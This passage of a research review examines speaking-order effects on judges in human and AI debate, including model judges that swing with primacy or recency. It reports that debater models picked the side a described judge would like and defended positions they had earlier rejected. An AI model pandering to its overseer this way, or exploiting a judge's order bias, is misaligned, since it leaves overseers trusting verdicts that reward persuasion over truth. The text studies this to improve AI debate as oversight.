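Unlike most jurors, tournament judges usually take detailed notes, and many are trained in the rules of the format. Notes help them remember the opening speech at the end of the debate, and the rules require them to ignore new arguments that arrive too late for a reply. Both should reduce the advantage of speaking last, so the final speech could influence an audience without notes or rules more than it influences these judges.

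Notes may also help the opening teams in British Parliamentary debates. A judge who has written down which team made an argument first can credit that team, while a lay listener may remember only the later, perhaps clearer version and credit the closing team. The order gap of −11 points may therefore partly reflect a way of judging that ordinary audiences don't use.

Even so, notes and training may not remove every order effect. In Sarnoff's experiment with coloured cards, some people overreacted to the last card even though the earlier ones were still on the screen. Debate judges also have a lot of discretion. NCFCA's *Choosing a Winner*, a guide for judges in an American league, says that even experienced judges can disagree in close rounds. *Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024, likewise attributes part of the randomness in teams'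 scores to judges' rankings. It aimed to find the most accurate way to rank teams, but data from so many tournaments could also give a much more precise estimate of the opening teams' advantage.

Live audience votes are a closer comparison with lay judges. *Winning on the Merits (2017)* examines 118 Intelligence Squared debates, in which experts argued before an audience that voted before and after. The side that gained more votes between the two votes won, so a side could not win just because most of the audience already agreed with it. The Pro side won 60 of the debates, or 51 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This is well above the 37 percent that Pro won on debate.org, so lay audiences do not favour Con everywhere. However, this win rate compares Pro with Con and does not measure the effect of speaking order.

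## What does the model predict for an AI debate with several rounds?

The belief-adjustment model predicts that whoever speaks last has an advantage in an AI debate where the two sides take turns. This advantage grows with every round that brings new arguments, though by less each time. It can turn into a disadvantage if the judge's attention falls or if the first speech settles the judge's opinion. These predictions are calculations from the model, not observations of real judges. In British Parliamentary tournaments, however, the opening teams did better.

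A judge who reasons correctly from the evidence may also favour the last speaker, because that speaker can pick a point that the opponent has no chance to answer.

### How the gap grows with each round

Take a judge who updates after every speech, and let each round contain one speech from each side. As before, a speech for the claim closes a share $a$ of the judge's remaining distance to certainty, and a speech against it removes a share $b$ of the judge's current belief. These shares stay the same throughout the debate. Let

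$$r = (1-a)(1-b).$$

One round changes a belief $S$ to $a(1-b) + rS$ if the claim's supporter speaks first, and to $a + rS$ if the supporter speaks last. The difference is $ab$, the gap for a single round. In the next round, the judge multiplies whatever gap already exists by $r$, and the new speeches add another $ab$. After $n$ rounds, the order gap is therefore

$$ab\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots + r^{n-1}) = \frac{ab\,(1 - r^n)}{1 - r}.$$

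With $a = b = 0.3$, $r$ is 0.49. A judge who starts at 0.5 ends with these beliefs:

| Rounds | Final belief, supporter first | Final belief, supporter last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.578 | 0.156 |
| Very many | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.176 |

Each speech moves the judge's belief to the other side of 0.5, however long the debate lasts, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops.

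The starting belief does not affect the gap, but it counts toward the final belief with a weight of $r^n$. That weight is 0.49 after one round, 0.24 after two and 0.12 after three. Two judges who start at 20 and 80 percent end only 7 points apart after three rounds. This could be a serious problem if a judge had good reasons for the starting belief. A judge who is 95 percent sure of a true claim would fall to 48 percent after three evenly matched rounds with the opponent speaking last. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong arguments on both sides would cancel out and leave the judge at 95 percent.

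The gap grows only if extra rounds bring extra material. Suppose each side has a fixed case that would close 66 percent of the distance if the debater presented it all at once. With one long speech each, the gap would be 43 points. If the debaters divided the same cases into three alternating speeches each, the gap would be 16 points, and with six it would be about 8. On this model, dividing a debate into more, shorter turns would limit recency.

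### Reversing the order in the second round

If the supporter speaks first in round one and last in round two, the first round's gap favours the opponent and the second round's gap favours the supporter. The first has shrunk by a factor of $r$ by the end, so they don't quite cancel. The side with the final speech keeps an advantage of

$$ab - r\,ab = ab\,(1-r),$$

which is 0.046 with the same numbers, compared with 0.134 when the order stays fixed. Reversing one round removes about two-thirds of the gap.

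In a longer debate, the side that doesn't give the final speech could speak last in every earlier round. This would reduce the gap to 2.4 points over three rounds and 1.4 points over four. But the calculation doesn't include any benefit from hearing a reply, and it assumes that a debater who speaks twice in a row is as persuasive the second time.

### A judge who decides only at the end

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge answers once, after the whole debate. The model allows for three results in this situation.

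If the judge revises a private opinion while reading, the gap after three rounds is still 16 points. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to revise this way when the material is complex, but Qiao and Lagnado found no clear recency effect when people read each side's whole case before judging.

A judge who combines all the speeches with equal weight before adjusting still has no order gap.

The third possibility is primacy. Suppose the judge anchors on the first speech and adjusts once for the other five. Speeches for the claim point to a belief of 0.8 and speeches against it to 0.2. If the supporter speaks first, the other five speeches average 0.44, and a judge who moves 40 percent of the way from 0.8 to 0.44 ends at 0.66. If the opponent speaks first, the judge ends at 0.34. The gap is −31 points, compared with −12 for one speech on each side.

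Primacy is also harder to avoid in the longer debate. To show recency, a judge would have to move more than halfway in a one-round debate and more than five-sixths of the way in a three-round debate. Moving exactly five-sixths of the way would give all six speeches equal weight.

### Long transcripts and falling attention

A three-round debate has six speeches, which is a short series. But if the judge separately weighs three arguments in each speech, the series has 18 items. *Belief revision towards long-series information* (Ayuananda and Utami, 2017) defines a long series as 17 or more items, and the model predicts a tendency towards primacy in a long series.

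The evidence on long series is mixed. Pinsker (2011) expected primacy with 40 items of company news but found recency, whereas Ayuananda and Utami report primacy among 116 accounting students who judged 40 pieces of audit evidence. Both studies presented the 20 favourable items in one block and the 20 unfavourable items in another, so neither shows what happens when the sides alternate.

Falling attention can be added to the calculation by making each speech less effective than the one before. With $a = b = 0.3$ for the first speech, the gaps are as follows:

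| Loss of effect with each speech | Order gap after one round | Order gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.0 points | +15.6 points |
| 10% | +5.1 points | +5.4 points |
| 20% | +1.2 points | −1.3 points |
| 30% | −2.7 points | −6.2 points |

In a single round, the first speaker gains only if attention falls by at least about 23 percent between the speeches. Over three rounds, a fall of about 18 percent per speech is enough. The contrast effect weakens as speeches lose force, while the first speaker in each round still gets slightly more attention than the second.

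### An early opinion that protects itself

Even an attentive judge might give less weight to speeches that contradict their current opinion, as the students choosing an electronic organiser seemed to do.

If a speech has only half its usual effect when it goes against the judge's current leaning, the gap for a judge who starts at exactly 0.5 is −10.5 points after one round and −20.5 after three. The opening speech creates a leaning, which weakens every reply and gives the first side's next speech an advantage.

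A judge who already favours the claim, starting at 0.7, leans towards it throughout the debate, whichever side speaks first, so the opening speech doesn't determine which way the judge leans. The model again predicts a recency effect, with a gap of about +9 points. This kind of bias would therefore help the first speaker mainly on questions where the judge has no prior view.

Discarding starting beliefs that fit the first evidence poorly has a similar effect. According to *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, this rule can produce primacy but not recency, whereas step-by-step evaluation with constant sensitivity can produce only recency. Finding either effect in an experiment would therefore count against one of the rules, at least for the kind of judge tested.

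### Unequal debaters

AI debate relies on the true answer being easier to defend. Suppose it is, and the honest debater's speeches have a strength of 0.4 while the opponent's have 0.3. If the judge's belief in the true answer starts at 0.5, it ends three rounds at 0.68 when the honest debater speaks last. When the honest debater speaks first, it ends at 0.48, so arguments that are a third stronger don't quite make up for the disadvantage of speaking first.

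If one debater's strength is 0.3, the last speaker wins a very long debate whenever the other's strength is between 0.23 and 0.43. Outside that range, the stronger debater wins in either order, though the order still affects the judge's belief.

Unequal strength cannot turn recency into primacy, because $ab$ is never negative. The same is true if both debaters use their best arguments early and weaker ones later, provided that each round's speeches have the same strength in both orders. For example, if their strengths fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0.075, the gap after three rounds is +8 points.

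### A final speech that nobody answers

The calculations so far assume that the final speech is as strong as the others. In practice, it may be more persuasive because nobody points out its mistakes. If it has a strength of 0.4 while every other speech has 0.3, the three-round gap rises from 16 to 28 points. That 12-point increase is almost as large as the effect of contrast over the whole debate.

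A judge can also be suspicious of the final speech, especially if it contains a new argument that the speaker could have made earlier. Reducing the speech's strength from 0.3 to 0.17 would remove the gap, and reducing it further would produce primacy. A rule against new arguments in the final speech could have a similar effect.

### Why a rational judge can favour the last speaker

The final speech can have extra strength even when the judge makes no errors. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a mathematical model called *feature debate*. Each debater proposes an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time for a fixed number of rounds, and every fact is true because an opponent could expose a lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities,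 updates by Bayes' rule, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

A judge might be 80 percent sure of a claim because a witness supports it. The claim's opponent then reveals that an interested party paid the witness a large sum the week before, and the judge's belief falls to 30 percent. The supporter could bring it back to 80 percent by revealing that the payment was for a car. The judge therefore ends at 80 percent if the supporter speaks last, but at 30 percent if the opponent does, because the judge never hears about the car. The order gap is 50 points, even though both facts are true and the judge responds sensibly to what the debaters reveal.

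The general argument needs only a short inequality. In a debate with one speech each, let $B(x, y)$ be the judge's final belief if the supporter reveals fact $x$ and the opponent reveals fact $y$. The supporter wants this number to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. If both play as well as possible, the final belief is

$$L = \max_x \min_y B(x,y) \quad\text{with the supporter first,}$$

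$$H = \min_y \max_x B(x,y) \quad\text{with the supporter last.}$$

$L$ is never greater than $H$, because the second speaker sees the first speaker's choice and can pick the best reply, while the first speaker has to pick a fact that will hold up against any reply. The same reasoning applies over several rounds. The order gap, $H - L$, is therefore zero or positive in feature debate.

The gap can be almost as large as the scale allows. In one example, a light starts off and changes state once for every switch that someone has flipped. All 20 switches have been flipped, but the judge initially thinks each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having been flipped. Each time a debater reveals a flipped switch, the judge becomes almost certain that the light is in the opposite state, because further flipped switches seem so unlikely. The last speaker can reveal one more switch or mention something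 irrelevant, whichever leaves the judge believing the speaker's answer. In a three-round debate, the judge would end at least 98 percent sure of whatever the last speaker was defending.

This resembles the endless swinging in the belief-adjustment model, but the judge in that model swings because strong beliefs are easier to weaken. The judge of the light would reach the same belief if the same switches came up in a different order. Speaking order matters here because it changes which facts the debaters reveal.

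Kovařík and Carey limit this judge's rationality in one important way, by assuming that the judge treats the facts as if nobody had selected them for effect. A more sophisticated judge might wonder why the opponent waited until the final speech to mention the payment, and give it less weight. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener takes the debaters' choices into account in this way.

### A large gap as a warning sign

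Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring the last-mover advantage because, if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably not leading to the truth. They are not worried about unfairness to the first speaker, since a designer can choose the order at random or have both debaters speak at the same time.

The two final beliefs can't both be close to the correct answer. In the example of the paid witness, they are 0.3 and 0.8, so at least one is 0.25 or more away from the correct answer, wherever it lies. In feature debate, any answer between $L$ and $H$ is an optimal choice for a debater, so optimal debaters might give an answer that is wrong by at least half the gap between $L$ and $H$. If both give answers within this range, the one who speaks second gains a reward equal to the distance between the two answers. Choosing the order at random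 gives each debater an equal chance of that reward, but it doesn't make the judge's conclusion more accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to win rates if exactly one of the two answers is true. A gap of 20 percentage points means the judge picks the false answer at least 10 percent of the time, averaged over both orders. This minimum holds whether the gap comes from the debaters' strategy or from the judge's psychology.

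A small order gap is much less informative, because a debate can fail in the same way in both orders. If each switch were equally likely to have been flipped or not, the judge would stay at 50 percent until the debaters had revealed all 20 switches. A three-round debate would then have no order gap, but the judge would learn nothing about the light.

The judge can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a claim is true only if four very unlikely conditions all hold, and they do. In three speeches, the supporter can establish only three of them, and the opponent avoids mentioning the fourth. The judge remains almost certain that the claim is false, whichever side speaks first.

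### Separating strategy from psychology

In the belief-adjustment model, the contrast effect widens the gap as rounds of equally strong arguments are added. In feature debate, the gap comes from the debaters' strategy and disappears once each debater has enough speeches to reveal every relevant fact, because the honest debater can then establish the truth alone. With 20 switches, 20 rounds would be enough. In a real debate, nobody knows in advance how many facts matter, so a gap that persisted after several rounds could still come from the debaters' strategy.

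A clearer test would use arguments that don't depend on one another. Kovařík and Carey show that if each fact has the same likelihood ratio regardless of what else the judge has heard, each side's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the supporter has three facts that multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2, while the opponent has two that multiply them by 1/3 and 1/2. Starting from even odds, two speeches each lead to odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, whichever side speaks first. Using all five facts would give 0.80, so this is another case where a zero gap doesn't guarantee the right answer. Since strategy creates no gap here, any gap in a real judge's beliefs would have to come from how the judge handles the evidence.

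Researchers can also roughly estimate the advantage of replying by comparing simultaneous and sequential debates. The order gap in simultaneous debates reflects only the judge's reaction to the order, while the gap in sequential debates also includes the advantage of replying. The difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate of that advantage, though debaters may also write different speeches under the two formats.

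The two sources could also cancel out. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might help the first speaker in realistic debates. If the judge gave too much weight to the opening speech, that could hide a last-mover advantage of the same size. Showing the speeches in both orders and averaging the judge's beliefs would then correct the anchoring, but the final speech would still have no reply.

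## Which debater do AI judges favour?

Some AI judges favour the debater who speaks last, some favour the one who speaks first, and some show no clear preference. In a large test of sequential debates, the second debater usually had the advantage. When researchers showed small models the same simultaneous debates in both orders, the models favoured the debater they read first, and the largest order gap was 66 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant order effect on the same debates.

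### Sequential debates

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held sequential debates on 145 questions with no agreed answer. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated one another in pairs: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each debater spoke three times, for about 200 words. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which explained its reasoning before choosing a side.

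Each of the six pairs of models debated every question twice, once with each model speaking first, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won significantly more. Significance at the usual 5 percent level requires about 163 wins, or 56 percent for the second debater and 44 percent for the first, so the order gap in each of those five pairs was at least +12 points.

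The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an uneven match in which o3 won 76 percent of the debates. When one debater is much stronger, fewer debates are close enough for speaking order to decide.

The speeches in a sequential debate can't be reordered, so Carro and colleagues held a new debate with the other model opening. This prevents the stronger model from always speaking second, but it doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the choice of side.

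The model that opened each debate also chose which side to defend, and its opponent took the other. Before choosing, the opening model read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own earlier answers. It often picked the side that such a judge would like, and so defended a position it had previously rejected. The actual judge did not have those values, because it was instructed to be objective.

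This could explain some of the second debater's advantage. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had preferred before the debate. The sides also seem to have mattered a lot to the judge, which chose the same side in an average of 86 percent of the 12 debates on each question. As in Public Forum debating, the choice of side can look like an order effect. Assigning sides at random would solve this problem, but having the other model open doesn't, because whichever model opens chooses the side.

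### The same speeches in both orders

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids this problem by using simultaneous debates and assigned sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated roughly 100 factual claims on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The judge read each debate in two separate runs, one with the true side first in every round and one with the true side second.

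The researchers also included a belief about the general topic in many judges' instructions. Some of these beliefs were correct and some were mistaken, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Three of the judges were small open models, which anyone can download and run.

| Judge | Belief given to the judge | Accuracy, true side first | Accuracy, true side last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
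| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 89.6% | 58.6% | −31 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 86.5% | 53.5% | −33 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | Correct | 94.8% | 29.3% | −66 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistaken | 21.9% | 5.1% | −17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistaken | 45.8% | About 19% | About −27 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mistaken | 25.0% | About 10% | About −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct | 90.9% | 96.0% | +5 points, not significant |
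| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mistaken | 7.1% | 9.1% | +2 points, not significant |

(The "about" figures are calculations from the average accuracy over both orders.)

All three small models showed a strong primacy effect, with or without the added beliefs. Without those beliefs, Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the true side came first and 42 percent when it came last. Gemma's figures were 68 and 27 percent.

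Order even determined whether the debate made judges more accurate. Before reading the debate, Gemma judges with correct beliefs chose the true answer 77 percent of the time. Afterwards, they chose it 95 percent of the time if the true side came first and 29 percent if it came last. Swapping the order must therefore have changed the verdict in at least 66 percent of these debates. A developer who kept only the debates in which both orders gave the same verdict would keep at most about a third.

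The belief-adjustment model doesn't explain these results well. Primacy can arise when judges anchor on the first speech, or when they form an early opinion and then defend it. But both happen mainly in judges who start without a view, and most of these judges had been given one.

Some of the effect may come from the order in which the answers are listed. If the answers are swapped whenever the speeches are, a judge that tends to pick the first answer listed could show the same gap. Researchers could check this by swapping the answers and the speeches separately.

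The same experiments also put limits on the order gaps of some larger judges, which saw every debate in both orders. Without added beliefs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 96 percent of the time on average. Its gap was therefore at most 8 points in either direction, because the most uneven split possible is 100 percent in one order and 92 percent in the other. GPT-5.2 averaged 90 percent, which limits its gap to 19 points in either direction. The gaps for Llama and Gemma were about 40 points.

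But these judges may have barely needed the debates. Before reading them, Gemini 3 Flash was already right 93 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time. AI debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, and changing the order may more easily sway a judge that is unsure of the answer.

### Earlier tests of AI judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates using much older models. Judges were about equally accurate in both, and the researchers concluded that the second debater's extra chance to reply was unimportant.

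Average accuracy is a poor test for order effects, however. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time when the true side speaks last and 60 percent when it speaks first. If each side is equally likely to speak last, the judge's overall accuracy is 70 percent, the same as that of a judge who is right 70 percent of the time in either order.

Kenton and colleagues also recorded whether judges chose the first or the second answer. Judges often favoured one position, and did so more strongly in debates than when they answered a question directly or questioned a single AI adviser. Holding each debate in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so the researchers recommended randomising the order instead, which requires half as many debates.

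Randomising the debaters' order is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy. It works less well for training, where each verdict rewards one debater. Neither debater can count on the better position, but a biased judge will still reward the wrong debater in many debates.

### Debates without a separate judge

Researchers also study *multi-agent debate*, in which several models discuss a question and try to agree on an answer. Unlike the debaters in AI debate, these models can change their answers, and they usually decide the outcome themselves.

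In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. They used ten combinations of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

The researchers measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone and the group later adopted one of those two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer 80 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 59 percent when it spoke last, an order gap of −21 points. The group's overall accuracy also fell, from 68.8 to 66.4 percent.

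The first speaker may have gained because the others gave in to it. Only the first model answers without having read anyone else's view, so when the strong model spoke last, it had already read answers from both copies of the weaker model. Xu and colleagues tested whether its willingness to give in mattered by telling it to be more or less agreeable. When it spoke last, its influence rose by about 10 points if it was less agreeable and fell by 11 if it was more agreeable.

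A debater who must keep defending an assigned answer can't give in like this, so the 21-point difference is weak evidence that a separate judge would favour the first speaker.

According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect. Models wrote their views independently, and the researchers changed only the order in which other models read them. Later views had more influence on the outcome. The two results are compatible because a model may give more weight to what it read most recently, while the first speaker in a live discussion gains by influencing what the other speakers write.

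Order effects can also fade during a long discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model debate American politics as a Republican, a Democrat and a person with no stated party, in all six speaking orders. Another model rated the attitude in each speech on a seven-point scale.

Speaking order significantly affected attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three participants tended to sound more right-leaning if the Republican had spoken first and more left-leaning if the Democrat had. After ten rounds of discussion, attitudes in the closing remarks tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral participant had spoken first.

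In the belief-adjustment model, by contrast, the order gap grows with each round. In Bandaru and colleagues' debates, the opening speech seems to have set a tone that later speeches gradually weakened. But the ratings measured what the participants said, so they don't show which side would have persuaded a judge.

### Moving one piece of evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) includes newer and more capable models. The researchers asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The models read ten pieces of evidence, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. The researchers put the strong piece first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the others in the same order.

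They compared the model's belief when the strong evidence came first with its average belief when that evidence came later. They measured the difference in *decibans*, a unit for odds in which an increase of 10 multiplies the odds by ten. For a model that is close to 50 percent sure, one deciban is a change of about 6 percentage points. The last column uses this rate to convert the results to percentage points. A negative number means that the evidence had more influence when it came first.

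| Model | Extra influence in first place | Approximate order gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 decibans | −6 points |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | +0.69 decibans | −4 points |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | +0.20 decibans | −1 point |
| Ibis0, without written reasoning | +0.18 decibans | −1 point |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 decibans | 0, not significant |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 decibans | +2 points |
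| Ibis0, with written reasoning | −0.27 decibans | +2 points |

(Ibis0 is a set of models that the researchers made by training Qwen3 to give more accurate probabilities.)

Four of the seven models showed primacy, but the effects were much smaller than in the debates with small open judges. The two large commercial models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, showed either no clear effect or slight recency. Both are considerably newer than Claude Sonnet 4, but their makers already had newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Igoe and colleagues acknowledge for help with their paper.

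The average can hide a more complicated pattern. For Ibis0 without written reasoning, the evidence had about as much influence in last place as in first, and less in between. Comparing only the first and last places would have shown no order effect. Benjamin warned of the same problem in experiments with people.

A debate could produce a larger effect, because it sets two strong cases against each other instead of surrounding one strong item with neutral ones. Igoe and colleagues also tested models on one supporting item and an equally strong opposing one, which is closer to a debate. They wanted to know how the models combined conflicting evidence, so they averaged the results over both orders. Reporting the orders separately would show whether the newer models favour the first or the last side.

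### Why a language model might favour one position

One proposed cause is how the models process text. Most language models are *transformers*, and when a typical transformer processes a word, it can use the words before it but not the words after it. A speech in a debate can therefore affect how the model processes later speeches but not earlier ones, which could favour the first speaker.

Another part of a model's design could favour the last speaker. Common methods of tracking word order tend to weaken the connection between words that are far apart. The model gives its verdict just after the last speech, so that speech may have the strongest connection to the verdict. Whether a model favours the first or last speaker could then depend on which tendency is stronger.

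The training data could also matter. News articles often start with the main point, while essays often end with the conclusion. A model that learns to predict such texts may learn to give extra weight to those positions. Igou and Bless found that listeners have similar expectations about where a speaker will put the most important arguments.

Later training may add to the problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. This would fit their finding that positional bias was stronger in debates, but they did not test the explanation.

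Igoe and colleagues' results show that a model's basic design doesn't fully determine whether it shows primacy or recency. All the Ibis0 models started from the same version of Qwen3, yet their results ranged from clear primacy to slight recency. Qwen3 itself showed less primacy when it wrote out its reasoning, and written reasoning had a similar effect on Ibis0. Perhaps a model that writes about the evidence first can return to early and late items in any order, then base its answer partly on its own summary.

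This may also help explain the large gaps in the simultaneous debates. The researchers measured the small models' leanings from the probabilities the models gave to the two answers, without asking them to reason first. Asking for reasoning might have reduced the primacy effect, but it would not necessarily have removed all bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning in the sequential debates, and the second debater still won more often.

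### Protocol, judge or the chance to reply?

The order gap depends on the judge. Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same simultaneous debates, but with correct prior beliefs, Gemma's gap was −66 points and Claude Sonnet 4's was +5. Neither the form of the debate nor the debaters' arguments can explain that difference.

It is harder to tell how much the debate format matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* contrasts the primacy effect it found with the advantage for second debaters in earlier experiments, and concludes that both the format and the judge affect position bias. But the two sets of experiments also used different judges and different kinds of questions, and the first speaker chose a side only in the sequential debates. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift from favouring the second debater to favouring the first.

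The chance to reply is a plausible reason for the second debater's advantage, since in Kovařík and Carey's model even a judge who makes no errors can favour the last speaker. But a reply can help the second debater without changing who wins, because a judge with a strong primacy effect might still favour the first debater in a sequential debate, though by a smaller margin.

To separate these influences, researchers could compare the order gaps in simultaneous and sequential debates, using one judge, one set of questions and randomly assigned sides. With about 400 independent verdicts for each combination of format and order, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps would be about 10 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with a second judge would show whether the value of a reply also depends on the judge.

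## How large are order effects, and do they replicate?

When people hear evidence on both sides and then rate how likely a claim is, the side heard last usually gains between 3 and 19 percentage points. Order can shift verdicts by more. Enough research groups have found this recency effect that it is unlikely to be a fluke, but its true size is uncertain, and some experiments found clear primacy. There appears to be no meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of order effects in two-sided cases, so there is no reliable average effect size.

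### What the reviews found

The fullest reviews come from accounting, and they describe results without pooling them. Trotman and Wright (2000) called the evidence on auditors mixed, even after two further studies. Kahle and colleagues (2005) reached a similar view. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, Pietsch and Messier (2017) write that accounting research generally confirms recency, but that several variables outside the belief-adjustment model reduce or remove it.

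One of those variables is effort. Pietsch and Messier describe a 1993 experiment by Kennedy in which people judged once, at the end, whether a company could stay in business. Auditors who knew the task showed no recency, but MBA students unfamiliar with it did. Having to justify the judgment reduced the effect. Experience reduces recency less reliably. It did not help auditors who had a lot of information to process, and in a few studies it increased recency. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* also reports recency among 57 practising auditors, who revised their opinion after each of four pieces of evidence.

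*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* contains the closest thing to a review of order effects in legal judgment, a list of eight studies that found recency, one that found primacy and one that found both. If order had no real effect and journals preferred significant results, primacy and recency should be about equally common, and a split as lopsided as eight to one would occur about 4 percent of the time. But the list omits Stone's primacy result and another that Tetlock reported in 1983, which Qiao and Lagnado mention, as well as the recency results of Anderson and of Walker and colleagues.

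*Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022) is more convincing than the other studies on the list because its result contradicted the researchers' prediction. In it, 407 law students read a murder case with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. The researchers predicted primacy but found recency in the ratings of guilt and no effect on convictions.

### The main studies on one scale

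The table gives order gaps in percentage points, with positive numbers for recency. Cells are empty where a figure is missing or does not convert to this scale.

| Study | Sample | When they judged | Same material in both orders? | Order gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, criminal case | | | Yes | +3 (ratings) | Recency |
| Physicians judging an infection | 315 | After each body of evidence | Yes | +8 (ratings) | Recency |
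| Wang and colleagues, aircraft, before training | 140 | After each fact | Yes | +9 (ratings) | Recency |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 120 | Half the cases at the end only, half after each side | Yes | +15 (ratings) | Recency |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 1 | 81 | After every piece | Yes | +19 (ratings) | Recency |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 1 | 78 | After each side | Yes | About +5 (ratings) | Not significant |
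| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 2 | 93 | After every piece of the first side, then once | Yes | +5 (ratings) | Not significant |
| Engel and colleagues, second study | 332 in all | At the end only | Yes | +15 (ratings), +27 (verdicts) | Recency |
| Engel and colleagues, second study | | Halfway and at the end | Yes | +11 (ratings), +25 (verdicts) | Recency |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 407 | | Yes | | Recency in ratings, none in verdicts |
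| *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, third experiment | 516 in all | Between the texts and at the end | Yes | +18 (answers) | Recency |
| *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, third experiment | | At the end only | Yes | −3 (answers) | Not significant |
| Bond and colleagues, electronic organiser | 118 | After every feature | Yes | −26 (choices) | Primacy |
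| Stone, mock trial | | After each side | Yes | | Primacy |
| Walker and colleagues, mock trial | | | Yes | | Recency in three of four conditions |
| 2023 World Universities Debating Championship | 576 debates | At the end | No | −11 (wins) | Opening teams ahead |
| Carro and colleagues, sequential AI debates | 290 debates per pair of models | At the end | No | At least +12 in five of six pairs (wins) | Second debater ahead |
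| Small open models judging simultaneous AI debates | About 100 claims | At the end | Yes | −15 to −66 (accuracy) | Primacy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging the same debates | About 100 claims | At the end | Yes | +2 and +5 (accuracy) | Not significant |

(The figure for Wojciechowski and colleagues is an average over their four groups, weighted by size.)

The median of the nine gaps in people's ratings is +9 points. This is only a rough guide, because several of the gaps come from the same studies and they weren't chosen to be representative.

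Order seems to affect verdicts more than ratings. Engel and colleagues found this, and Qiao and Lagnado's results point the same way. Among people in their study who judged after every piece of evidence, the test statistic for verdicts implies a gap of roughly 25 to 30 points between orders, compared with 19 points for ratings. The law students are an exception, since order changed their ratings but not their verdicts. Perhaps few of them were near the level of certainty they needed to convict.

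### Replications and registered predictions

A direct replication repeats an earlier experiment as closely as possible. Few have been done on experiments in which two sides argue a whole case. No preregistered study, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, appears to have repeated Miller and Campbell's vaporizer trial or the mock trials by Stone and by Walker and colleagues.

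Some results have been replicated. Furnham reproduced Anderson's recency effect in 1986. Wojciechowski and colleagues had psychology students judge the Polish cases under supervision, then judge them again three weeks later with small changes such as new names. The students showed recency both times, even though many recognised the cases the second time. Rating the first half strengthened recency on the first occasion, as it had for the lawyers and lay people, but not on the second. This makes it less certain that the strengthening effect is reliable.

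Other results have not replicated as well. Heard and colleagues found no order effect when they re-examined the physicians' task, though they changed how the information was presented. After a week's delay, Johnson did not find the primacy expected from the vaporizer trial. Neither experiment repeated the original exactly, so the changes may explain the failures.

The clearest preregistered success is the +18-point gap in the homeopathy experiments, though these had no rival speakers.

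Researchers have tested first impressions of people more thoroughly. *Forming impressions of personality* (Asch, 1946) is the classic source for primacy in lists of adjectives. Sullivan (2018) found a small primacy effect of this kind, but no evidence for a pragmatic explanation, in which readers treat the order of the words as a hint about what the speaker means. This counts somewhat against extending Igou and Bless's pragmatic account of order effects in persuasion to lists of traits.

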